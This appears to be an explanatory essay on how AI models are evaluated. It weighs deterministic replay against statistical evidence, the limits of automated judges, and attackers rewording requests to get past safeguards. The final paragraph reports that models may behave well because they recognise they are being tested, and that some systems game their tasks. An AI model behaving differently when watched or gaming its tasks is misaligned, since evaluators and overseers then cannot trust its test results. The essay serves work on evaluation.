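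But a deterministic system also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a hospital assistant recommends the wrong dose for one in 500 phrasings of a question. If no assessor tried that phrasing, determinism wouldn't reveal the error, and the assistant would repeat it every time the phrasing came up. Identical inputs are also rare in a hospital, because patients' records differ. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request can produce an unsafe answer even when repeating the original never does. Requiring determinism is useful for record-keeping and accident investigations, but it protects much less against untested inputs.

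People who prefer statistical evidence can point out that society already relies on it. Patients respond differently to the same drug, and regulators approve drugs based on trials that estimate how often they help and harm. Manufacturers test samples of a component to learn how often it fails. The Princeton University researchers note that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. By the same logic, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 uses should be judged like a drug that causes a serious side effect in one patient in 10,000, by whether its benefits justify the risk.

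The comparison with drugs works less well when someone is trying to cause harm. Attackers search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, whereas patients in a trial don't look for a harmful dose. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests can therefore greatly underestimate how often attackers succeed. The comparison with components is also limited, because many of their failures come from separate flaws or wear, while copies of a model share every weakness. A prompt that defeats one copy will work about as often on the others. A provider can also replace a model under the same name, whereas a drug company can't quietly change the molecule after the trial. Evaluators can deal with this by holding the version fixed, but attackers' searching and the shared weaknesses make statistical evidence much stronger for ordinary use than for deliberate misuse.

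Both arguments assume that assessors can tell a good output from a bad one. If they can't, exact replay lets them examine the same puzzling answer again, and repeated sampling gives them a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Suppose that 4% of a model's answers are harmful, and that the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 8% of all answers. A thousand more runs would make the 8% estimate more precise but no closer to 4%. Even simple tasks can have this problem. Errors in τ-bench, for example, could make a confident, correct agent look overconfident. When the Princeton researchers kept only verified tasks, the agents' predictability scores almost all improved.

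An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work back from 8% to 4%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking judges against human labels on a representative sample, and mentions statistical techniques that use such labels to correct automatic scores. Neither is possible when people can't label the sample, for example when a model writes a plan for a chemical synthesis that no available expert can assess.

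A mechanical check can sometimes replace the expert. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof without reading its 17 million lines, and assessors can judge a simulated break-in by whether it reaches the target. Where no such check exists, assessors often ask whether the AI system does at least as well as what it would replace. Lee and colleagues warn that the older system may never have been certified either.

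Evaluators also worry that a model may behave well because it has recognized that it is being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models that believe they are unobserved. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, is less pessimistic and sees fairly strong evidence that current systems that game their tasks are not doing so for a very long-term goal. However, that evidence also comes from evaluations, and Mallen says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the test settings.
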